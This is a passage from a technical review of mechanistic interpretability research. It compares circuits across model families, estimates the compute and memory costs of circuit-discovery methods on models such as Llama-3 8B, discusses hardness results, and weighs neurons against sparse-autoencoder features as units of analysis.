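In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues also found learned features for the last digit of an item's position, so that "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. They saw similar number representations in other models. They call this "a weak form of universality", which seems right. The weights show that a head can count upwards, but not that each model relies on it equally or connects it to the same other components.

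Mamba differs more from these models, since it has no attention heads and instead carries a running state from one token to the next. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, which has the same tokenizer and training data. They trained sparse autoencoders on both, ran a million tokens through them, and looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with those of each Pythia feature.

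The best matches between Pythia and Mamba features had an average correlation of 0.74. Replacing Mamba with a second Pythia trained from another seed raised the average to 0.76, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Even a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.81. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and more complex features matched less well.

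Wang, Ge and colleagues also found an induction circuit in Mamba much like a transformer's. The main difference is that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state while processing the next token.

Features that activate together don't necessarily have the same function. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares Mamba and transformer circuits and reports an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23. It reports that 5% of features are transferable.

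### Four tasks in three models

Two models can have the same parts and use them for different tasks. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for this in Pythia 1B and two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of 64 separate networks, only eight of which run on each token.

The four tasks were indirect objects, greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding, in which the model reads where two people live and has to name one person's city. This gives 12 combinations of task and model. Xu used the same "screen-and-ablate" method for all of them:

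1. Choose an attention pattern that the task might need and score every head on it. For name movers, the score is the attention that the last token pays to the right name, divided by the attention it pays to the other name.
2. Mean-ablate the top-scoring heads together, usually five of them, and record the change in accuracy.
3. Remove the same number of random heads from the same layers and compare. Xu repeated this with ten random draws.

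The random draws are needed because removing any five heads can do some damage, and someone who tries enough attention patterns will eventually find one with a large effect.

The table gives the results for indirect objects as changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The intact models scored 90.4%, 87.8% and 58.6%. The ± figures are standard deviations across the ten draws.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
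|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads from the same layers as the S-inhibition heads | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads from the same layers as the name movers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |

Each model depends most on a different type of head: Pythia on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition heads, which steer it away from the repeated name, and OLMoE on name movers. Removing induction heads lowered performance by at most 3 points in any of the models, although the circuit in GPT-2 small includes them.

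Xu concludes that the search method transfers between models but the circuits do not. According to the paper, no two of the 12 combinations share the same most important type of head with a similar effect. This is slightly overstated, because previous-token heads are the most important type for variable binding in both OLMo and OLMoE, where removing them lowered scores by 32 and 38 points.

The models also look more alike if we ignore which type of head comes first. S-inhibition heads matter about equally in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMoE, removing them didn't reduce accuracy, but it cut the average logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Accuracy doesn't reflect this drop because it measures only whether the correct name has the higher logit.

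Xu describes Pythia's name movers as correlates of the task, since removing them alone does no harm. But removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered the score by 53 points, 20 more than removing only the S-inhibition heads did, and the model then preferred the wrong name on average. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small could produce this pattern.

The 82-point drop needs more cautious interpretation, because Xu's ten-draw results don't cover the previous-token heads. On the sequence task, even removing five random heads from layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 lowered Pythia's score by 21 points on average and by 73 in the worst draw. However, removing the previous-token heads had no effect on Pythia's greater-than accuracy, so they aren't essential to everything the model does.

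Xu often compares an effect with its control by taking their ratio, which can mislead when the control is near zero. The ratios for OLMoE's name movers and OLMo's S-inhibition heads are 34 and 4.8, but the two effects are much closer when measured in standard deviations from their random averages, at 3.4 and 2.7. The effect of OLMo's name movers is less than one standard deviation from its random average, so there is little evidence that they matter more than random heads.

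Results on the other tasks were just as varied:

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Heads that attend to the start year: −69 (random: 0) | The same type: −1 | Previous-token heads: −6; heads that attend to the start year: −5 |
| Sequences | Heads chosen by attention to the current item: −38 (random: −21) | The same screen: −81 (random: −57.5) | Previous-token heads: −58 |
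| Variable binding | Heads that attend to the right city: +37 | Previous-token heads: −32 | Previous-token heads: −38 |

Removing the selected heads from Pythia raised its accuracy on variable binding from 49% to 86%. Most of these heads attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, and Xu thinks their output had been interfering with the task.

Previous-token heads rank first in OLMoE on three of the four tasks, and Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models of this size generally rely on them. One model is weak evidence for that generalization, especially since these heads lead by only 6 points to 5 on the greater-than task.

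The sequence results don't contradict Gould and colleagues, because Xu selected heads by their attention patterns rather than their outputs. Pythia's top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one, so this method may have missed Pythia's successor heads.

This is a single-author study with one training run per model. Five heads is few compared with the 26 in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, and is a larger share of Pythia's 128 heads than of the 256 in each of the other models.

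More worryingly, GPT-2 small fails the indirect-object task in Xu's test. It gave the right name 13% of the time and preferred it to the other name on 57% of prompts, which is close to chance. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found that it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time on very similar sentences. Xu treats the failure as a limit of small models and doesn't resolve the conflict. One possible cause is that Xu required the names to be single tokens in the three larger models but not in GPT-2. GPT-2 is not part of the 12 combinations, so an error there wouldn't necessarily affect them, but someone should rerun the experiment before relying on its finer details.

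### One method in three families

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found more agreement between families. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, from three different developers, on a task in which the model has to label a sentence by following examples. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then give a new complaint. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to work out their meaning from the prompt. The proposed method has four parts:

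1. In the middle layers, "writer" heads copy the class of each example (complaint or compliment) into the stream of the label that follows it.
2. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads in later layers find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them.
3. A "gate" signal indicates whether any label has occurred more than once. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the start of the prompt and the model favours neither label.
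4. "Brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

Gao and Gao count a link in this account as replicated if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction, the 95% interval excludes zero, and a matched control has no effect beyond noise. Effect sizes don't have to match, and they differ by up to a factor of three.

For example, the researchers changed the class of one example sentence and copied the outputs of 20 reader heads from the changed prompt into the original run. This reproduced about 60% of the change in the model's preference between the labels in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3, and about half in Llama. The link counts as replicated in all three.

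| Link | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label's stream holds both the label and the example's class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gate acts partly through the readers' queries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brake heads push against the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late attention heads and MLPs relay some of the readers' output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing the heads that detect repeated labels changes the answer as predicted | Yes | No | No |
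| Two heads carry much of the new sentence's class | Yes | No, many heads | No, many heads |

Gao and Gao expect some links in any transformer that does this task, because of how attention works. For example, a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head with nothing to read still has to attend to some token. They say a fourth model without these links would falsify their account. But if the architecture forces a link, finding it in three models tells us little about whether training tends to converge on the same solution.

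The links that training is free to vary are a better test, and the results there are mixed. Brake heads appear in both Qwen and Llama. Removing 24 of them raised the right label's lead in log-probability by 1.39 in Qwen and 1.90 in Llama, compared with 0.22 and 0.12 for random heads. But the readers are in layers 21–29 of 36 in Qwen and layers 14–27 of 28 in Llama. The gate is also much weaker in Llama, which still gives one of the labels on 67% of prompts where no label repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. Some links are untested in one or two of the models; the writer heads, for example, are untested in Llama.

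The heads that reduce the lead in Llama would have been easy to miss, because when Gao and Gao removed 288 of the model's heads one at a time, none changed the lead by more than 0.12. A study that finds no important head of some type in a new model may therefore have missed a large group of weak ones. Xu, who used groups of five, could have missed such a group too.

The training data can also affect whether a part develops. When Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on a version of the task, no gate appeared in six runs. They then changed the data so that relying on a label that had occurred only once no longer helped, and a gate formed in all four runs that learned the task. Two families may therefore share a part because their training data made it useful, and a family trained on different data might not develop it.

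### Code structure in two models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust, such as loops and imports. For each element, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that use it as code and 50 in which its keyword appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. The element's "circuit" was the set of neurons active on all the code prompts, and did not include the connections between them. The main measure was the share of these neurons that the keyword alone did not activate.

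The rankings of elements by their share of dedicated neurons were broadly similar in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But in both languages, the share peaked much later in Qwen (around layers 17–19 of 28) than in DeepSeek (layers 6–7 of 32). Wilam concludes that a list of concepts can carry over from one model to another, but that researchers have to find the right layers again in each new model.

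The evidence that a circuit carries over to another model family is mostly correlational. Wilam removed neurons only from Qwen and only for Python. Four Python elements clearly passed the test and two were marginal. For "break", removing the selected neurons had less effect than removing random ones.

The gap between the layers may also be partly an artefact of the activity threshold. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its absolute value was above 0.5, in both models and at every layer. If values are generally larger in some layers, the peak will depend on that as well as on code structure. A simple classifier could tell code from keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the information is not confined to the late layers.

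Nobody has yet measured the overlap between circuits in different model families in a way that is easy to interpret. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report Jaccard indices of 0.38 to 0.73 for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but these scores depend on which edges count as the same in two models. The researchers explain only that they aligned features by how their activations correlate. They give no rule for pairing features, no minimum correlation and no score for chance matches.

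### A disagreement of fact or of level?

Most of the disagreement is about the level at which to compare models. Xu compares which type of head matters most and finds differences. Gao and Gao check whether each step has an effect in the same direction, a much easier criterion to meet, and find a good deal of agreement.

Applying Gao and Gao's rule to Xu's results helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. S-inhibition heads would come close to replicating on indirect objects, because removing them weakens the preference for the right name in OLMoE and lowers accuracy in the other two models. Previous-token heads would fail even this lenient rule, because removing them lowers Pythia's accuracy by 82 points but improves accuracy in OLMo and OLMoE. If that result holds up under a proper control, the models really do the task differently, and a coarser description would only hide the difference.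 The conflict over GPT-2 small is also factual, and rerunning the test would settle it.

Almost none of this evidence comes from frontier models, the most capable ones. Gould and colleagues studied successor heads in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the code models have about 7 billion. The two studies that compare families by removing or patching heads on whole tasks use models with 1 to 4 billion active parameters, and OLMoE is the only mixture-of-experts model among them. Xu suggests that a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4 if the differences persist at that scale, but nobody has tested this.

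## How does the cost grow with finer units and larger models?

Using finer units adds almost no computation to scoring a model's parts, because a single backward pass gives the gradient at each one. Most other steps need more computation as the units get finer. Checking the scores by patching takes one run per unit, and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of units.

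### Counting the parts of Llama-3 8B

The model has 32 blocks, each with an attention layer of 32 heads and an MLP layer of 14,336 neurons.

| Unit | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP layers | 32 × 2 | 64 |
| Heads and MLP layers (nodes) | 32 × 32 + 32 | 1,056 |
| Edges between these nodes | See below | 1,592,881 |
| MLP neurons | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Pairs of MLP neurons in different layers | (32 × 31 / 2) × 14,336² | About 10¹¹ |

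Each head has three inputs (queries, keys and values), and each input can receive an edge from the token embedding and from every head and MLP in earlier blocks. An input in block 10 therefore has 1 + 9 × 33 = 298 possible sources, so 32 × 3 × 298 = 28,608 edges lead into that block's 32 heads. Over all 32 blocks, the heads receive 1,574,400 edges. The MLPs, which can also receive edges from the heads in their own block, receive 17,424, and the final output receives 1,057. The total is 1,592,881 edges, which matches the figure in *Query Circuits* (2025).

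The same paper counts 2,235,025 edges in GPT-2 XL, which has less than a fifth as many parameters but 48 blocks. The edge count depends on the number of heads and layers, not their width, so a larger model can have fewer edges, although running it takes more compute. Neuron counts do depend on width.

### How many runs each search takes

The table compares four methods for P pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, n nodes and e edges. The learned-mask methods give each unit a number between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted values, and train these numbers to preserve the model's output with as few units as possible. The compute they need depends on V, the number of times training uses a prompt pair.

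| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Llama-3 8B, 200 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch per node | P × (n + 2) | 0 | 211,600 forward |
| ACDC | About P × e | 0 | 319 million forward |
| Attribution patching | 2P | P | 400 forward, 200 backward |
| Learned masks | Up to 3V | V | Up to 300,000 forward, 100,000 backward |

The last row assumes 500 rounds of training on the 200 pairs, the setting Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) used in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. ACDC needs only one run per edge, although their paper states that it needs n² runs for n edges.

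Using neurons instead of heads and MLP layers as the units raises the count in the first row to 92 million forward passes. Attribution patching still takes 400 forward and 200 backward passes. A learned mask also takes the same number of passes per visit as before, though training may need more visits to converge.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) timed three of these methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using one H100 GPU. Edge Pruning, the paper's own method, learns a mask for every edge. The last column gives the circuit's KL divergence from the model, where lower is better.

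| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts | KL divergence (200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | Not run | 0.92 |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25 |

EAP's running time grows with the number of prompts, while Edge Pruning trains for a fixed number of steps, so Edge Pruning becomes faster at around 25,000 prompts. EAP's circuits were also far worse than Edge Pruning's, and using more prompts didn't improve them.

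With 200 prompts, ACDC took about 0.58 seconds to test each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. At the same speed, testing all of Llama-3 8B's edges would take 11 days, and testing every pair of its neurons would take about 1,900 years. The actual times would be much longer because Llama-3 8B has around 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

### Why storing and checking cost more than scoring

Scoring individual neurons adds little to the runtime of EAP-IG, because the backward pass already computes the gradient at every neuron on its way to the early layers. Scoring a neuron then takes only one multiplication. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), the CircuitKIT library took 140 seconds to run EAP-IG on Llama 3.2 1B with 528 units and 147 seconds with 1,179,648.

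Scoring connections is harder to scale than scoring neurons because each connection needs its own multiplication and its own place in memory. At four bytes per score, the scores for Llama-3 8B's neurons take up 1.8 megabytes, while those for its neuron pairs take up 408 gigabytes, about 25 times as much as the model's weights at two bytes per weight. To see whether different prompts use different connections, a researcher would need to keep separate scores for each prompt, which would take 82 terabytes for 200 prompts.

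Memory can also run out at coarser levels. To score edges in Llama-3 8B, EAP stores a vector of 4,096 numbers for each of 1,057 source components at every token. At 2 bytes per number, that is 8.7 megabytes per token. A 20-token prompt takes 173 megabytes, and 200 such prompts processed together take 35 gigabytes. Smaller batches solve this but are slower. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) ran EAP on GPT-2 medium one prompt at a time for this reason, and still finished 32 prompts in about a minute.

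Edge masks are harder to fit in memory because each component may read a different mixture of earlier outputs. The model therefore has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into a single residual stream. By the end of Llama-3 8B, that means storing up to 1,057 vectors per token instead of one.

Other fast scoring methods also need a lot of storage. *Beyond Patching* (2026) searches for circuits by comparing gradients between prompts. One of its runs took at most 3 minutes and 2 gigabytes of GPU memory, but it also needed about 50 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 80 gigabytes of scratch space. Its main buffers take 7 bytes per parameter per prompt when each prompt has a single phrasing. With 200 prompts and all of Llama-3 8B's parameters, that would be about 11 terabytes, so in practice the search would have to cover only part of the model.

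Measuring every neuron's exact effect by patching, to check the gradient-based scores, would take 458,752 runs per prompt, which is the computation that gradients avoided. A researcher can patch only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, but this identifies neurons whose scores are too high while missing those whose scores are too low. Looking for backup components by removing components in pairs takes even more runs, because there are 557,040 pairs among the 1,056 nodes and about 10¹¹ among the neurons.

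Testing a finished circuit as a whole takes only a few runs per prompt, but assembling it can be slow, and someone still has to read the result. *Query Circuits* reports that selecting the highest-scoring edges takes less than a tenth of a second, whereas building a connected circuit edge by edge took 24 seconds for 10,000 edges and 12 minutes for 300,000. EAP-IG with five steps took 4.3 seconds per prompt to find and evaluate a circuit, so edge-by-edge assembly can take longer than scoring.

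### What a layer can explain and what neurons add

A layer-level result can show where in the model something important happens and which layers a task doesn't need, but not what a layer computes or whether two tasks that need the same layer also use the same neurons. It can also miss important neurons whose effects cancel out. If one neuron raises the logit difference by 5 and another in the same layer lowers it by 4, patching the whole layer shows an effect of 1.

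Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) ran into the first limit in *Induction Meets Biology*, a study of how protein language models fill in a missing amino acid in a repeated sequence. Their circuits contained about 14% to 17% of the components. They included only a small share of the attention heads but most of the MLP layers, at every depth, so they show little more than that MLPs matter.

In ESM-3, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, keeping only the highest-scoring 3% or so of neurons in each layer of the circuit gave a faithfulness of roughly 0.80, compared with 0.85 for the circuit with whole layers. Examining individual neurons also revealed details that a list of important layers would have missed. Some neurons responded to one amino acid and others to a group with similar chemistry. Another set was active inside repeats and worked against the correct answer. ESM-3 also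 used neurons sensitive to the protein's local shape, while a related model, ESM-C, did not.

Starting with layers and then looking inside them also reduces the number of connections. If 3% of neurons were enough in Llama-3 8B too, which nobody has shown, 430 per layer would remain, and the number of neuron pairs between layers would drop from 10¹¹ to about 92 million. The risk is that wrongly dropping a layer at the start also excludes all its neurons.

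### Searching several levels at once

Haider and colleagues avoid the two-stage search by training masks for attention layers, MLP layers, heads and neurons together. If the mask for an MLP layer ends at zero, the method also removes all the neurons in that layer. The table shows what remained in GPT-2 small.

| Task | Heads (of 144) | MLP layers (of 12) | MLP neurons (of 36,864) | KL divergence | KL divergence, Edge Pruning |
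|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 34 | 6 | 9,735 | 0.466 | 0.169 |
| Gendered pronouns | 32 | 3 | 3,291 | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| Greater-than | 9 | 6 | 3,366 | 0.048 | 0.044 |

In the comparison, Edge Pruning kept all 12 MLP layers on every task, so most of the neurons in a coarse circuit seem to be unnecessary. But on the first two tasks, the smaller circuits match the model's predictions much less closely. The comparison in neurons is also uneven, because Edge Pruning doesn't remove individual neurons.

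The small indirect-object circuit may not be the model's own mechanism. Training rewards the circuit for preferring the right answer by a margin, as well as for matching the model, so training may favour components that do the task well over those the model relies on. For example, the circuit has no attention heads in layer 8, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues found two of their four S-inhibition heads.

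Node masks save a lot of memory because they don't need separate streams. Haider and colleagues' node-mask search used 6.3 gigabytes on GPT-2 small, compared with 33 for Edge Pruning and 73 for EAP, though the EAP figure is high mostly because the whole dataset was loaded as one batch. The search took 350 seconds, but the times they list for EAP and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues had published for an H100, so the times being compared may come from different hardware.

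A node mask shows which units matter but not which of them exchange information. The researchers could recover some of these connections by searching for edges among the surviving nodes. On the indirect-object task, this search removed more than half of the remaining edges and needed only 1.3 gigabytes of extra memory.

The method also ran on Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same layout as Llama-3 8B. The indirect-object circuit kept about 92 of the 1,024 heads and 23 of the 32 MLP layers. For pronouns, the method removed 81% of the MLP neurons, but about 88,000 remained.

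### Heads against neurons in CircuitKIT

Seth and colleagues compared the levels more directly, running the same search on the indirect-object task in Llama 3.2 1B and keeping 70% of the units each time. They scored each circuit by patching, which gives everything outside the circuit its corrupted value, and by ablation, which sets it to zero.

| Search | Units kept | Patching score | Ablation score |
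|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, heads and MLP layers | 371 of 528 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| EAP-IG, "neurons" | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| EAP, heads and MLP layers | 371 of 528 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| EAP, "neurons" | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.89 | −0.35 |

EAP-IG still worked fairly well at the finer level, but plain EAP did not. Under ablation, plain EAP's circuit scored below the corrupted baseline, which suggests that a single gradient is too rough an estimate for units this small.

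Only 11% of the 1,179,648 units in this comparison are MLP neurons, so it is weaker evidence about neurons than it seems. The other 89% are individual numbers in the heads' outputs, since the total is 16 × (32 × 2,048 + 8,192). Counted the same way, Llama-3 8B would have 4.65 million units instead of 458,752. Keeping 70% of the units at every level also doesn't test the main attraction of finer units, which is that a much smaller share might be enough. A better experiment would hold faithfulness fixed and compare the share of units that each level has to keep.

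### Token position

These counts include each head or neuron only once for the whole prompt, although it may matter at only one token. Treating it as a separate unit at each position also makes the circuit finer. In a 20-token prompt, Llama-3 8B's 1,056 nodes become 21,120 and its neurons become 9.2 million. Its edges become about 32 million, even without recording which earlier token a head reads from.

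The scores again take little extra compute, because the backward pass produces a gradient for every token. Searches usually sum the scores across tokens, which can hide a unit that contributes +2 at one token and −2 at another.

The main difficulty is choosing prompts. Attribution patching subtracts values token by token, so a clean prompt and its corrupted partner must have the same number of tokens. Seth and colleagues had to drop 69 of 334 pairs for this reason when they built a circuit for refusing harmful requests. A position-specific circuit has an even stricter requirement: every prompt must have the important words in the same places, or someone must label the tokens by role, such as "second mention of the name". This is manageable for sentences written from a template but difficult for ordinary text.

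### Why no search can promise the smallest circuit

Trying every subset of nodes is impossible, since the 1,056 nodes of Llama-3 8B have 2¹⁰⁵⁶ subsets, or about 10³¹⁸. An algorithm might skip nearly all of them, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that for many versions of the problem, no algorithm can always succeed in a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP. The proofs are for multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network in a transformer's MLP layers, with single neurons as the units.

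| What the search has to find | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit below a size limit that gives the network's output | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that, when patched, produces another input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
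| A circuit of any size that gives the network's output, plus one neuron it can't lose | Efficient | Open |

In the NP-complete cases, checking a proposed answer is easy but finding one can be very hard. If a circuit must work on all inputs, even checking it is difficult, because one has to rule out failure on every one.

The first four problems stay hard even in shallow networks, and even if an algorithm is allowed to fail occasionally. For the versions that ask for the smallest possible set, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size.

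The problem in the last row is easy because binary search solves it. The network works with no neurons removed and breaks with all of them removed, so if neurons are removed in any fixed order, there must be a point where the network works but removing the next neuron breaks it. To find such a point, the search first tests the network with the first half of the list removed. If the network still works, the search continues in the second half; otherwise, it continues in the first half. Repeated halving takes 19 tests for 458,752 neurons. The neurons left at that point form a sufficient circuit. The circuit needs the next neuron in the list, but any number of the others may be useless.

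Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal and argue that ACDC, which removes one component at a time, is well suited to finding one. This would explain why ACDC can return a faithful circuit that is far from minimal, as Shi and colleagues found for published circuits.

A heuristic might also do well for other reasons. The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier than that, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The NP-complete versions can be translated into logic problems for which good solvers exist. Testing for backups is feasible when only a few heads are suspected, since ten heads have only 1,024 combinations, whatever the size of the model. The proofs also require the circuit's output to match the model's exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a close match. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee,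 but they don't show that a search will fail on a particular language model.

### The largest searches so far

According to Shao and colleagues, most direct searches have been run on models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The main exception they give is a study that ranked nodes instead of edges in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

Bhaskar and colleagues searched for individual edges at a larger scale than most, in CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 edges. They looked for circuits that evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True", once with an instruction in the prompt and once with worked examples. The two circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges, less than 0.04% of the total, and came within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy. The search needed 32 H100 GPUs. At two bytes per weight, the model would take about 26 gigabytes and fit on one GPU, so the search used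 most of that hardware. The researchers examined only a small region of one circuit by hand and left a full explanation to future work.

Cheaper searches have reached less far or given up some detail:

| Model | Search | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | Masks on edges (Edge Pruning) | 32 H100 GPUs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Masks on nodes, down to neurons | One 40-gigabyte GPU |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | ACDC at lower numerical precision | NVIDIA H20 hardware |

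The last row comes from *PAHQ* (2025), which found the original ACDC too computationally demanding to run on anything larger than GPT-2 small. The larger models therefore have no ordinary ACDC circuit for comparison, and it is unclear how much the lower precision reduced accuracy on them.

Shao and colleagues avoid a compute-heavy search by predicting the circuit from a smaller model, but learning the prediction also takes compute. To predict the indirect-object circuit, they trained on 55,280 prompts from other tasks, each of which needs several passes through the large model. Attribution patching on 200 prompts takes three passes per prompt, so the prediction would have to replace a few hundred such searches before it saved any compute. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses regression to infer connections between neurons without patching.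 According to the paper's analysis, whether this takes less compute than EAP-IG depends on how many locations in the model are included.

A circuit in a large model may also look too big to understand partly because of the search method used to find it. *Query Circuits* reports that, on single prompts in the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B, ordinary EAP-IG couldn't reach a faithfulness of 0.4 even with 300,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's total. Generating several candidate circuits and keeping the best reached that level with 5,000 edges.

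## Are neurons or learned features the better small unit?

In modern language models, circuits made of neurons can be about as small and faithful as circuits made of learned features, and using neurons doesn't require a second model that only approximates the first. This is a good reason to try neurons first. But most of the new evidence is about whether single neurons are interpretable, and nobody has yet shown which unit better explains what a model does.

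### Why researchers left neurons

Researchers first studied neurons, but many neurons responded to things with no obvious connection. The most famous example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons and learned features in a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature, rated over one range of its activation, scored 12. According to Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an OpenAI project from 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

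The leading explanation was superposition. If so, each neuron takes part in several concepts, and studying neurons one at a time will not separate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further objections from this period. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

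*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, though, that a neuron with several meanings doesn't prove superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two concepts. The first concept sets both neurons to 1, and the second sets one to 1 and the other to −1. Each neuron responds to both concepts, but there are enough neurons for both, and the two directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere. Rotating the axes would give each concept its own axis, without a dictionary of thousands of features.

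### What learned features cost

Each neuron has an activation a, which varies from token to token, and a fixed vector w, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion. Leaving out constants, the output of an MLP layer is exactly

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

A sparse autoencoder describes the same output with learned features, which have activations f and directions d:

output = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

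Learned features are attractive because only a few of them are active on any one token. But getting them requires training an autoencoder, and nobody has a description of the error, which is the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

Autoencoders can introduce large errors. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit of features needs autoencoders in several layers, which could increase the error. The estimate is a rough extrapolation from scaling curves and is now two years old. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed in a reply but warned that it is hard to convert worse predictions into an equivalent reduction in compute.

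Learned features can also be misleading. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* cites two known faults, splitting and absorption. In splitting, one concept breaks up into several narrower features, such as one for each breed of dog. In absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a feature for European cities might not fire on "Paris" because a separate Paris feature does, so anyone relying on the general feature's description would wrongly expect it to fire. Shafran, Geiger and Geva write in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* that autoencoders also often perform poorly in causal evaluations, which test whether changing a feature has the expected effect.

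Two dictionaries trained on the same model don't learn exactly the same features, as Wang, Ge and colleagues found with Pythia-160M. Neurons also differ between separately trained models, but within one model they are fixed. Two researchers who study neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B are studying the same thing, and they could follow it through training without fitting a new dictionary at each checkpoint.

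### Small circuits made of neurons

These drawbacks seemed acceptable while circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of features. In November 2025, the research lab Transluce published evidence that much of this gap came from how earlier work had compared the two. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* is the paper version.

Earlier comparisons treated the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as the "neurons". In Llama 3.1 8B, that vector has 4,096 entries, each of which mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. The layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with single neurons during training, but not with single output entries. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller.

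The researchers tested this on subject–verb agreement, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. When they ranked units by integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than learned features. With RelP, the attribution method that did well on the MIB benchmark, the two needed circuits of similar size. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and removing them did nearly as much damage as removing everything. The feature circuits could include an autoencoder's error as a unit, so the comparison did not penalise features for what they leave unexplained.

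A list of 200 neurons doesn't describe how they work together. When the researchers also had to choose which connections to keep among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

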